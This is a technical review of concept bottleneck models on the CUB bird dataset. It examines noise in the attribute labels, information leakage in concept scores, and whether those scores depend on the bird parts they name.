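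$$\text{agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K_t}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{ij}=v_{ij}\right].$$

Workers' labels match the vote on about 82% of all pairs. About 55% of the pairs were answered "definitely", and the labels match on about 84% of those. This implies a match on roughly 80% of the rest, so workers agreed with the vote almost as often when they were unsure as when they were certain.

As with concept accuracy, 82% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most labels are "absent". Each of the 28 questions has roughly one answer, so the share of the 112 attributes labeled "present" can't be much above a quarter, and a fifth is a reasonable guess. Two sets of labels with about that share would agree on about 65% of pairs by chance.

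Under the same guess, the worker and the vote differ on about 20 of a typical photograph's 112 labels. According to Saralajew and colleagues, 64–65% of disagreements are attributes that the worker marked as present and the vote changed to absent. That gives about 13 such attributes per photograph, and about seven that are present only according to the vote. If the voted list has 22 attributes, the worker marked about 15 of them and about 28 in total, so the vote keeps only a little over half of the attributes the worker marked.

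Saralajew and colleagues describe 82% as the score that a perfect reader of the photographs would get against the voted labels. This assumes that the workers' labels are correct, but they often aren't. In one example from the paper, a worker labelled a bird's body and tail although only its head was visible. A perfect reader would avoid such mistakes and could score above or below 82%, depending on how many of the disagreements come from workers' mistakes. Published CBMs match about 97% of the voted labels. A model probably couldn't do that from visible evidence alone, because a photograph of a bird with a brown crown gives no evidence for the label "red crown".

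Another comparison in the same paper suggests that much of the variation between workers is noise. CBMs and CEMs trained on the workers' labels matched the workers' labels on test photographs about 80% of the time, but matched the voted labels, which they had never seen, 84% of the time. A network that can't predict an individual worker's mistakes will tend towards the typical answer for similar birds, which is close to the voted label. The networks might also have recognised the species and inferred its attributes, so the result doesn't prove that the voted labels are more accurate.

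### Does poor visibility explain the disagreements?

Saralajew and colleagues name three sources of disagreement: attributes that a photograph doesn't show, the vote, and workers' mistakes. They call observability "a primary driver of annotation noise", because agreement is lowest for attributes hard to see, such as the tail's, and higher for overall colour and size.

Their own figures on the direction of disagreement don't fit this explanation well. Different causes should produce different patterns of mismatched labels, as a count from one photograph shows.

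| Cause | Marked by the worker, absent after the vote | Not marked by the worker, present after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The crown is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| A brown-crowned female in a mostly red-crowned species | 1 | 1 |
| Workers split between "buff", "brown" and "white" | 1 | 0 |
| The worker marks an extra colour | 1 | 0 |

Hidden parts produce mismatches in the last column, so they can explain at most 35–36% of all disagreements. Differences between the sexes produce equal numbers in both columns, so they can't account for the imbalance either. The excess in the other column must come from causes like those in the last two rows, where workers use different names for the same colour or mark more than the majority does.

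The certainty scores also suggest that poor visibility isn't the main cause of disagreement between workers. Keeping only the "definitely" answers removes every attribute that a worker marked as not visible, but agreement rises by only two percentage points. The imbalance is also stronger among the most certain labels.

Hidden parts could account for more of the mismatches if workers guess. A worker who can't see a tail may guess its colour, and a wrong guess adds a mismatch to both columns. But guessing still wouldn't produce the imbalance, and most guesses should disappear once only "definitely" answers remain. Visibility probably does help explain which attributes have the worst labels, but the number of possible answers may matter too. A question with few options has a smaller share of safe "absent" labels, so its agreement will be lower however clear the photograph is.

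Asking several people about each photograph and agreeing in advance on what counts as "buff" would improve the labels more than excluding hidden parts would.

### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues collected labels that record probabilities. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and asked each person all 28 questions about each of two CUB photographs. They released the resulting 4,984 answers as CUB-S. For each question, participants selected every option they thought plausible and used a slider to give each one a probability from 0 to 100. If a bird's back was hidden, a participant could spread the probability over several colours, whereas CUB would have offered a single "guessing" rating.

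For eye colour, nearly everyone's probabilities added up to about 100, as expected if each bird has one eye colour. The totals varied much more for upper-body colour, partly because several colours can be correct at once. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish "definitely brown and white" from "either brown or white".

Collins and colleagues also checked whether people's probabilities were accurate, so that options given 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. Most participants did reasonably well, partly because colours such as purple were easy to rule out with a 0. They tended to give too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and 0 and 100 were the most common values. The interface also influenced the answers, which show a peak at 50, where its bars started.

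This check has a weakness because Collins and colleagues compared participants' answers with the average of CUB's original labels for the species, which they say is not definitive ground truth. A participant who was correctly 100% confident that a female of the invented species had a brown crown would look badly overconfident. They also found real mistakes when they inspected answers by hand, so the measured errors reflect both human error and variation within species.

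CUB-S can't give an error rate for CUB as a whole, because about half of its photographs are ones that several trained CBMs and CEMs had all misclassified, and these are probably harder than average. CUB-S does show how artificial the usual simulated interventions are. When Collins and colleagues used the participants' probabilities as corrections, some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others did the reverse.

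### Training on deliberately wrong labels

To test how much wrong attribute labels matter, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) added more of them in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained CBMs with the same kind of network as Koh and colleagues, but flipped each attribute label with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
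|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Species accuracy falls sharply while concept accuracy still looks high. If a fifth of the labels are "present", a model that always answered "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 80%, only 5.4 points below the 85.4% in the table. The last column shows that noise also harms the second half of the model, which learns the wrong connections between attributes and species. At 40% noise, the model names the right species only about half the time, even when it receives the correct value of every attribute.

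When Park and colleagues flipped 10% of the attribute labels, species accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points. Corrupting the attribute labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both the attribute and species labels.

Label noise harms some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts qualify. At 40% noise, these concepts have an accuracy of 39.6%, while the others stay at 98.6%. Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but ambiguity alone should push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. A simpler explanation is that these are mostly the attributes that a given bird has. A model trained on noisy labels might tend to predict "absent", which would be right for most attributes but wrong for these. Their share of about 23% also fits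 the rough estimate of how many attributes are present. This could also explain why the five most influential concepts are all susceptible for 189 of the 200 species, since a bird's own attributes are often the best evidence for its species.

They also tested a remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, which is a training method that looks for network settings where small changes do little harm. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise. The gain was slightly larger without added noise, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to improve training in general rather than specifically correct for bad labels.

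The experiment in this table shows that a CBM is sensitive to wrong attribute labels, but it can't show how much CUB's existing errors lower accuracy. The 18% disagreement in CUB's labels doesn't imply a loss of about 20 points, because workers' errors differ from random flips. Workers confuse similar colors, such as buff and brown. Random flips mostly turn "absent" into "present", because most labels are "absent". At 20% noise, if a fifth of the original labels are "present", half of the resulting "present" labels are false, including absurd ones such as a purple belly on a crow. The 0% row also contains errors, since it uses the voted labels, in which the females of the invented species have red crowns.

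### Photographs of the wrong species

Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked CUB's species labels. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) reports that they found 494 errors. In 252 cases the bird belongs to none of CUB's 200 species, and in 242 it belongs to a different CUB species from the one on its label. The paper gives the error rate as about 4.4%, although 494 of 11,788 images is 4.2%.

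CUB's species labels are more accurate than the workers' knowledge of birds would suggest, mainly because Flickr users tend to know what they have photographed. For 40 species that the experts checked in full, 81% of the raw search results were correct before any worker saw them. When ten Mechanical Turk workers identified species in a quiz with 37 possible answers, their majority answer was wrong more than 30% of the time. The workers marked body parts as well as bird enthusiasts did, though. Naming a colour is probably between these two tasks in difficulty, but Van Horn and colleagues didn't test it.

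During filtering, the workers also rejected an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of each species, and these tended to be the difficult ones. CUB therefore has fewer awkward views than a birdwatcher's own collection would, so results on it may be somewhat optimistic.

Errors in the species labels have little effect on the attribute vote, because each species has only about 2.5 mislabeled photographs on average, and these matter only where the vote is close. The effect on the mislabeled photographs themselves is larger, because each one receives the complete attribute list of the wrong species. Its original attribute labels may still be right, since they came from a worker who described what was in the picture.

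Van Horn and colleagues found that wrong species labels do little harm in training. On the 40 species, a classifier was right 78% of the time whether it was trained on all 6,475 unfiltered search results or only on the 5,257 photographs that the experts had approved. Requiring five workers' votes for each photograph left only 1,277 photographs and lowered accuracy to 68%. Removing the errors also made almost no difference across all 200 species. These were simple classifiers built on the features of an existing network, so the finding might not hold for a larger network that can memorise individual labels.

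Errors in test labels matter more than errors in training labels. If the test photographs have the same error rate as the rest, a perfect bird expert would score about 96%, and a gap of one or two points between two strong models could come from label errors alone. Error rates can also vary widely between classes. In the ImageNet training images they checked, the experts found that 11 of 1,300 magpie labels were wrong, compared with 260 of 1,294 kite labels.

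### Photographs that are also in ImageNet

Caltech warns that a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on some of CUB's test photographs, a problem that relabelling cannot fix. The warning also covers any network pretrained on Flickr pictures, including many trained on images from the web.

A network that trains on a CUB test photograph in ImageNet doesn't necessarily learn the photograph's CUB label, because the two datasets label birds differently. One of ImageNet's 59 bird classes is "albatross", whereas CUB's labels name the particular kind, such as the black-footed albatross. But the network may still learn features that suit that photograph unusually well. If training on CUB then builds on those features, the test no longer measures only how the network handles new photographs of birds.

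The warning does not include a count of shared photographs, so the size of the effect is unknown, but its upper limit can be calculated for any assumed overlap. If 5% of the test photographs are shared, and a model gets all of these and 70% of the others right, its measured accuracy would be 71.5% instead of 70%. A difference of 1.5 percentage points could change which of two published models looks better.

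Comparisons between methods that start from the same pretrained network are safer, since both have trained on the same photographs. The risk is greater when the pretrained networks differ, for example when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on a much larger collection from the web. Familiar photographs can also inflate concept accuracy, because with voted labels a network that recognises a photograph and its species can get all 112 attributes right without detecting any of them in the image. A researcher can test for this by searching the pretraining images for copies of CUB's test photographs and reporting accuracy with and without them, but only if the pretraining images are public.

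## What does high accuracy on CUB show about a concept bottleneck model?

High accuracy on CUB shows that a concept bottleneck model can identify bird species and predict the attributes assigned to each species by vote. A model can do both without detecting those attributes in the photograph, and recent experiments suggest that published models get much of their accuracy from other cues there.

### The original results

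In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared their independent, sequential and joint training methods with a standard network that predicts species directly.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The standard network produces no concept scores, so its concept accuracy comes from a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the network's frozen outputs. Earlier concept-based systems had been clearly less accurate than ordinary networks, so a joint model within 2.4 points of the standard one was encouraging.

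Koh and colleagues also report that the bottleneck models have an F1 score of 0.92, and F1 doesn't count correctly predicted absences. If they pooled all image–concept pairs, an F1 of 0.92 and an error rate of 3.4% imply that about a fifth of the labels are "present", so always answering "absent" would be about 80% accurate.

Interventions also improved species accuracy, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) instead chose which concepts to ask about for each image, preferring those that the model was unsure of and that would change its answer. They report gains of 5–10% over competing methods after five questions, on CUB and two sets of medical X-rays.

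Although the joint model was more accurate without corrections, the independent model benefited most from them. One reason is that the class predictor in the sequential and joint models takes raw scores as input. These have no fixed maximum, so Koh and colleagues couldn't enter a 1 for "present" and instead used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data. When they trained a joint model whose class predictor takes probabilities, its species accuracy fell to 77.6%, but corrections worked better.

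In a parallel experiment on knee X-rays, a joint model that put little weight on the concepts performed slightly worse when given the correct ones. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well interventions will work.

### Getting every concept right by lookup

As the example of the two crown colours showed, a model that recognises the species can score 100% on voted labels by outputting that species' list of attributes, even when the photograph shows only the bird's head.

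The reported accuracies are about what this strategy would produce. Suppose a model only recognises species, with an accuracy of 80%, and recites the matching list. When it is wrong, it recites the list of a similar species, which differs from the right one on, say, 18 of the 112 labels. (Two unrelated lists with 22 attributes each would differ on about 35.) Its concept accuracy would be

$$1 - 0.20 \times \frac{18}{112} = 96.8\%,$$

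and the joint model of Koh and colleagues scored 96.9%. The figure of 18 is a guess, so the close match is partly luck, and it doesn't prove that the joint model works this way. But concept accuracy on voted labels can't rule it out.

Saralajew and colleagues tested how closely the outputs of a concept embedding model (CEM) resemble the species lists. They rounded its 112 scores to "present" or "absent" and found the nearest of the 200 lists. The nearest list differed from the rounded scores on 3.9 labels on average, and it belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs. By comparison, a crowd worker's labels for a photograph differ from the list for its species on about 20 labels. The CEM learned from the voted lists, so successful training should produce this resemblance, but a user who reads its scores is mostly reading the standard description of a species.

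### How a correct concept score can carry the species

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have black wings. A model gives "black wing" a score of 0.95 for every photograph of A and 0.85 for every photograph of B. Both scores round to "present", so its concept accuracy is perfect. The class predictor computes $20 \times \text{score} - 18$ and predicts A if the result is positive.

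| | Photograph of A | Photograph of B |
|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | black | black |
| "Black wing" score | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| $20 \times \text{score} - 18$ | +1 | −1 |
| Answer | A | B |
| Answer after a person sets the score to 1.00 | A | A (wrong) |

The model names both species from a property they share, so "it has a black wing" can't be the reason for telling them apart. The last row is worse for anyone who wants to use interventions, because a person who correctly confirms that B's wing is black turns a right answer into a wrong one.

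Rounding the scores would solve the problem in this small example, since both birds would get a 1. But in a CBM trained on voted labels, the 112 rounded scores together can still identify the species.

### Early evidence of leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even when the concept predictor is trained without the final task's labels. They removed every four and five from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every remaining image. These concept labels contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so a second network that predicted odd or even from the two concepts should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time when given the first network's concept probabilities.

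This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "present" and "absent". A seven and a zero are both "not a four", but one may look slightly more like a four than the other. The probabilities therefore give the second network a rough position for each image, from which it can infer other properties.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In a synthetic dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues defined the class by whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and gave the model labels for only two of them. The best possible predictor using only those two labels would reach an AUC of 0.875, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number. Adding spare units without labels didn't solve this, because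 those units didn't reliably represent the missing concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found similar behaviour on medical images in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained CBMs to grade knee arthritis from one concept at a time. On a scale from 0 to 3, a joint model had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, while a predictor given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint model's one score must have contained more than the concept. Independent models did about as well as the predictor given the true concept. This fits with how they are trained, since their class predictor doesn't receive or influence the predicted scores during training.

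On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues have only indirect evidence of leakage. They compared the concepts that mattered most to each model's species predictions with those that mattered to a predictor given the true concepts. Agreement ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. These importance scores depend on the method used to compute them, so the X-ray result is stronger evidence.

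In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) attribute the advantage of soft scores to two faults: an insufficient set of concepts and a concept predictor that isn't expressive enough. They found that training on soft scores improves class predictions but harms concept accuracy and interventions. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that training a score to predict a concept never limits it to that concept, and they add a penalty for any other information the score keeps.

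### Measuring leakage

Newer measures of leakage use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives two definitions in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. If $C_j$ is the label of concept $j$, $\hat{C}_j$ its predicted score and $Y$ the class, a model has task leakage when

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y),$$

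and leakage between concepts when $I(\hat{C}_j; C_k) > I(C_j; C_k)$ for some other concept $k$. In the example of the two black-winged species, the label "black wing" carries 0 bits of information about the species and the score carries 1 bit, which is everything there is to know. If only A has a yellow breast, the "black wing" score also carries 1 bit about breast colour.

With real models, these quantities are hard to compute because the scores are continuous and a concept may be represented by a vector. Researchers have to estimate them, and they need cases with a known answer to check the estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset for this purpose. A small network generates each class label from the true concepts and a leakage term. One setting controls how many input features go into the concepts, and another controls how much of the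 remaining information enters the leakage term. A good leakage measure should rise and fall with these settings.

Noisy labels are again a problem when applying the definitions of leakage to CUB, because the definitions compare a concept's score with its label, not with the bird itself. If a worker often mislabels black wings and a network detects them correctly, the network's score will be more informative about the species than the label is. The definitions would count this extra information as leakage, even though it is only about wing colour.

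### What the true attributes alone can predict

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the attributes alone. They trained the classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, using the usual 112 attributes and no images. They couldn't use voted labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, because a classifier would only have to learn which list of attributes belongs to which species.

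The best classifier, a small neural network, identified the species correctly in 37.5% of test photographs, compared with 0.5% by chance. With the "not visible" answers masked, a linear classifier reached 32.5%, boosted decision trees 36.0% and the small network again 37.5%, so the choice of classifier isn't the main limit on accuracy. Masking everything except the "definitely" answers made the results much worse, since it discards nearly half the labels.

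Published CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%, about twice the 37.5% reference. Saralajew and colleagues themselves give two reasons why this reference is not necessarily the highest accuracy a model could legitimately achieve.

The workers' labels contain mistakes, and even a few mistakes can lose a lot of information. Suppose two species differ on three attributes and a fifth of the labels are wrong. The best possible rule is to choose the species that matches at least two of the three labels, and it would still confuse the two species 10.4% of the time. CUB has 199 other species that a bird could be mistaken for, and several may be that similar. Better labels of the same attributes would therefore give a higher reference accuracy.

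An image also shows more than a yes-or-no label can record. Two species may both have a "brown back", one the colour of sand and the other the colour of chocolate. If a network scores them 0.7 and 0.95, the scores carry real evidence about how brown each back is. The black-winged birds example has the same pattern of scores, and the two cases differ only in what causes it.

Given the 37.5% figure, the burden of proof is on the model's designer. If a model scores 75%, something other than the recorded attributes accounts for roughly half of its correct answers, and a birdwatcher may or may not accept it.

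### Do the answers come from the concept scores?

To find out where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM, then fitted linear probes that predict the species from the concept scores alone. If a model is much more accurate than its probe, it probably uses information that its concept scores don't show.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
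|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM | workers' | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | workers' | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM's accuracy was higher than the probe's by 7.2 points with voted labels and 15.3 points with the workers' labels. The missing information is in the vectors that the CEM passes to its class predictor. A linear probe fitted to those vectors reached 75.0% and 68.6% respectively, close to the CEM's accuracy, so linear probes are strong enough for the comparison. Someone who inspects only the CEM's concept scores therefore can't see the full basis for its answers.

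The CBM's gaps are smaller, at 3.6 points and 1.0 point. A plain CBM predicts the class only from its concept scores, so these gaps probably arise because its class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. Saralajew and colleagues mention this possibility but had no second probe to test it.

The rounded scores of the CBM trained on workers' labels are 112 yes-or-no answers, like the labels themselves, but they give a species accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 37.5% for the workers' labels. The network may have averaged out the workers' mistakes and described the birds better than they did, or it may have recognised the species and filled in typical attributes. The probes can't distinguish these explanations. The model's concept accuracy is only 80.2%, and always answering "absent" would probably give about 75%, so its species accuracy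 is better evidence of how much it learned.

With voted labels, rounding costs almost nothing, which fits the lookup account. Once the scores form a species list, their exact values hardly matter.

### Shrinking what the network can see

The probes don't show how class information gets into the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suspected four design choices: how much of the image affects each feature, whether concepts share one internal representation, whether the length of the feature vector affects the scores, and whether the species labels help train the concepts.

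They built a model that computes each concept score separately at every position in the image and keeps the highest value. They trained it only on the voted concept labels, then fitted a probe to its frozen scores. To limit how much of the image each position's score could depend on, they replaced the usual ResNet50, whose features cover most or all of the image, with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of the image, which is 224 pixels wide and cropped around the bird.

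| Visible area | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the whole image with a 33-pixel patch lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a local patch. Results for the smaller patches are harder to interpret, because a nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a bill. Concept predictions also get worse at those sizes, so the loss of shortcuts probably explains less of the drop in species accuracy to 32% and 16%.

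Joint training does the opposite, raising the probe's accuracy by 12 points and lowering concept accuracy by 20, to less than the roughly 80% that a model would get by always answering "absent". A badly placed cut-off between "present" and "absent" could explain part of that loss. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also fell from 83 to 72 (out of 100), because the species labels made the scores less accurate measures of their concepts.

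Replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the patch size. The two networks also combine information differently, and a weaker network would lower the probe's accuracy too. The joint run provides a partial check that Saralajew and colleagues don't spell out. It shows that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches can reach at least 55% species accuracy, so the network's limits could explain at most 17 points of the 29-point fall from 72% to 43%. A direct test would train the same BagNet to name species without any concepts.

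Saralajew and colleagues also take the closeness of the 42.8% to the 37.5% from the true attributes as a sign that the scores now carry about as much class information as the labels. That argument is weaker than the ablation, since the 17-pixel model's accuracy is just as close to 37.5%, but below it. The 33-pixel model also matches 90.4% of the voted labels, while the workers' labels match only 82%. It probably still recognizes species to some extent, because a small patch of a bird's head can be enough to identify the species.

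The other two design choices had less clear effects. Making all concepts share one representation lowered both concept and species accuracy, probably because the scoring method forces concepts visible in the same patch to compete. In a separate test of vector length on a standard CBM, longer feature vectors pushed many concept scores to their extremes at once. Removing all effects of length cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, so concept accuracy can stay nearly the same while almost all the information about the species disappears.

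### A case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Someone who builds a CBM for a new task will rarely have labels for every property that matters. If the labelled concepts leave out scales, for example, a model that uses only those concepts can't recognise reptiles reliably. Its designer can either accept poor accuracy or let the model use other information as well.

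He calls a concept set complete if the image adds no information about the class once the concepts are known, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, where $X$ is the image. The appendix describes CUB's 112 concepts as complete by construction, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. The two descriptions are based on different labels. The voted labels give each species a unique list of concepts, which is enough to identify it, but the best classifier using the workers' labels is 37.5% accurate.

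Espinosa Zarlenga created an incomplete task by keeping only 22 of the concepts, with voted labels. An independent CBM identified species with 47.6% accuracy on this task. A "hybrid" CBM, which adds 500 units with no assigned meaning to the 22 concepts, reached 73.3%. Its concept scores were about as good as the independent CBM's (an AUC of 93.7 against 93.9), and it gained more from interventions.

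The hybrid model needed special training to do this. Leaky models often ignore corrections on the incomplete task, because they can get the answer from elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy adds a term to the training loss that measures the species error after every concept has been set to its labelled value,

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{class}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right].$$

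The class predictor then has to work well with corrected concepts, and the other units learn to supply information the concepts lack. In one test, this term made an ordinary network respond usefully to corrections even though it had never been trained to predict concepts.

He also checked whether the hybrid model uses concepts in the same way as a model without leakage. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights. The hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the additional loss term, the hybrid and independent models shared only 2.0.

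This is good evidence that the hybrid model still uses its concepts, but a list of the top five doesn't show how much the other 500 units contribute in total. They must contribute a lot, since the hybrid model is 26 points more accurate than the model without them.

### Harmless and harmful leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires that each concept representation split into a part that holds the concept, $\bar{C}_j$, and a remainder, $R_j$. The remainders together must supply what the concept labels lack,

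$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

and what the concept says about the class must stay in its own part,

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_j \mid R_j, \hat{C}_{-j}) \approx I(Y; C_j \mid C_{-j}),$$

where $-j$ means all the other concepts.

The example of the two black-winged species fails the second condition because the model encodes the species in the "black wing" score itself, so correcting the score erases that information. Suppose the model instead gives both species 0.95 for "black wing" and stores the difference in a separate unit, +1 for A and −1 for B. If a user then sets "black wing" to 1.00, the model still identifies both species correctly. The leakage no longer damages interventions, but the user can't see why the model chose A over B. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this limitation and argues that a partial explanation from this kind of model is better than an equally partial one from a much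 less accurate model.

However, the definition doesn't specify what the separate unit responds to. It could be the curve of the bill, which the concept list omitted, or the sea behind the bird. If both predict the species equally well in the training photographs, both satisfy the formulas. Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately leaves such shortcuts aside, on the grounds that they affect all neural networks. But whether the unit responds to the bird or the background matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a particular CBM.

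The intervention results have a related weakness because the corrections also come from the voted lists. Each correction therefore adds evidence about the species, even when it is wrong for the bird in the photograph. A person who corrected only what she could see would give different, probably less helpful information. Interventions using labels that people gave to each image would be a fairer test of whether leakage is harmless.

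Koh and colleagues built a dataset, TravelingBirds, that could help test whether models rely on shortcuts. They cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place, then shuffled the pairings at test time. The standard network's species accuracy was 37.3%, while the joint and independent CBMs reached 51.8%, so concepts shared between species gave some protection against the change in background. Even so, those CBMs misidentified the species of nearly half the birds, although their concept accuracy was about 93%.

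Nobody seems to have tested the hybrid model on the images with shuffled backgrounds. If it still outperformed the independent CBM on them, its unlabelled units would probably be responding to the bird, but if the advantage disappeared, those units would have learned the background instead.

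## Do concept scores depend on the part of the bird they name?

In most concept bottleneck models tested on CUB, a score such as "black wing" depends only weakly on the wing, and hiding the wing often barely changes the score. Even in a model that computes each score from a small patch of the photograph, the scores for bellies, wings and tails tend to peak on the head.

Researchers can test whether a concept score depends on the part it names by using CUB's keypoints, which mark the positions of bird parts. They use the keypoints to check where in the image the score comes from, or to hide the part and see whether the score falls.

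### The percentage of correct keypoints

To compare a concept score with a keypoint, a researcher has to give the score a position as well. The usual choice is its peak, the point in the photograph that contributes most to the score. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) is the share of peaks that lie close enough to the keypoint of the named part:

$$\mathrm{PCK}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\lVert p_i-k_i\rVert}{224}<\alpha\right]$$

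Here $p_i$ is the peak and $k_i$ the keypoint for the $i$-th of $N$ image–concept pairs, 224 is the width of the image in pixels, and $\alpha$ sets the tolerance. Saralajew and colleagues, who use this version, mainly report results for $\alpha = 0.15$, or about 34 pixels. (Their text describes the divisor as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula uses the image width.)

Suppose the score for "white belly" peaks at pixel (176, 56) and the belly's keypoint is at (120, 130). The two points are $\sqrt{56^2+74^2} \approx 93$ pixels apart, or 0.41 image widths, so the peak counts as a miss. If the beak is at (185, 60), about 10 pixels from the peak, the belly score probably comes from the head. The same peak would count as correct with $\alpha = 0.5$, which tests little more than whether the peak is on the bird. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a randomly placed point would be correct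 about 7% of the time, and less often for keypoints near the edge of the image.

### Occlusion and control masks

A peak shows where the evidence for a score is strongest, but the score might stay high without that evidence. An occlusion test checks this by blurring or blacking out the named part and measuring how far the score drops. The mask can also lower the score because the photograph no longer looks like the training images. Researchers therefore compare the drop with the effect of control masks, which hide a random area or an unrelated part.

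For example, blurring the wing might lower the "black wing" score from 0.90 to 0.50, while blurring a random patch lowers it to 0.80 and blurring the beak lowers it to 0.85. The wing blur lowers the score by 0.40, which is 0.30 more than the random patch does, so the score depends on the wing. If all three blurs lowered the score to 0.50, the drop would not show that the wing in particular matters.

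### Early examples from heat maps

Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to trace individual concept scores back to the pixels of CUB photographs. For "wing pattern", the maps of both a joint and an independent CBM covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three heat-map methods highlighted the leg, although both models predicted the concept correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes a similar case in which a model predicted that a sparrow's bill was shorter than its head without relying on the bill. Concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, even when they named different parts.

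These are examples rather than measurements, and a bad map can result from the heat-map method rather than the model. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing methods might not suit concept bottleneck models.

### Scoring the maps

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned such examples into a benchmark. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a heat map for each concept, and placed a box of 90 × 90 pixels around its peak. A concept passes on an image if the box contains the keypoint of the named part. With $I_c$ as the images that have concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ as the box and $k_c(x)$ as the keypoint, the score averages the results within each concept and then over all $C$ concepts:

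$$S=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf{1}\left[k_c(x)\in r_c(x)\right]$$

They tested each type of model on eight networks pretrained on ImageNet. Five were convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring pixels, and three were transformers, which can combine distant parts of an image from the start.

| Model | Five convolutional networks | Three transformers |
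|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM (passes on only yes-or-no concepts) | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM (needs no human concept labels) | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (adds concepts to a trained network) | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

If the images are the usual 224 pixels wide, the box covers 16% of the picture. The older models' results on transformers are therefore close to what a randomly placed box would achieve. The heat maps may be part of the problem, because Grad-CAM++, which produced them, was designed for convolutional networks.

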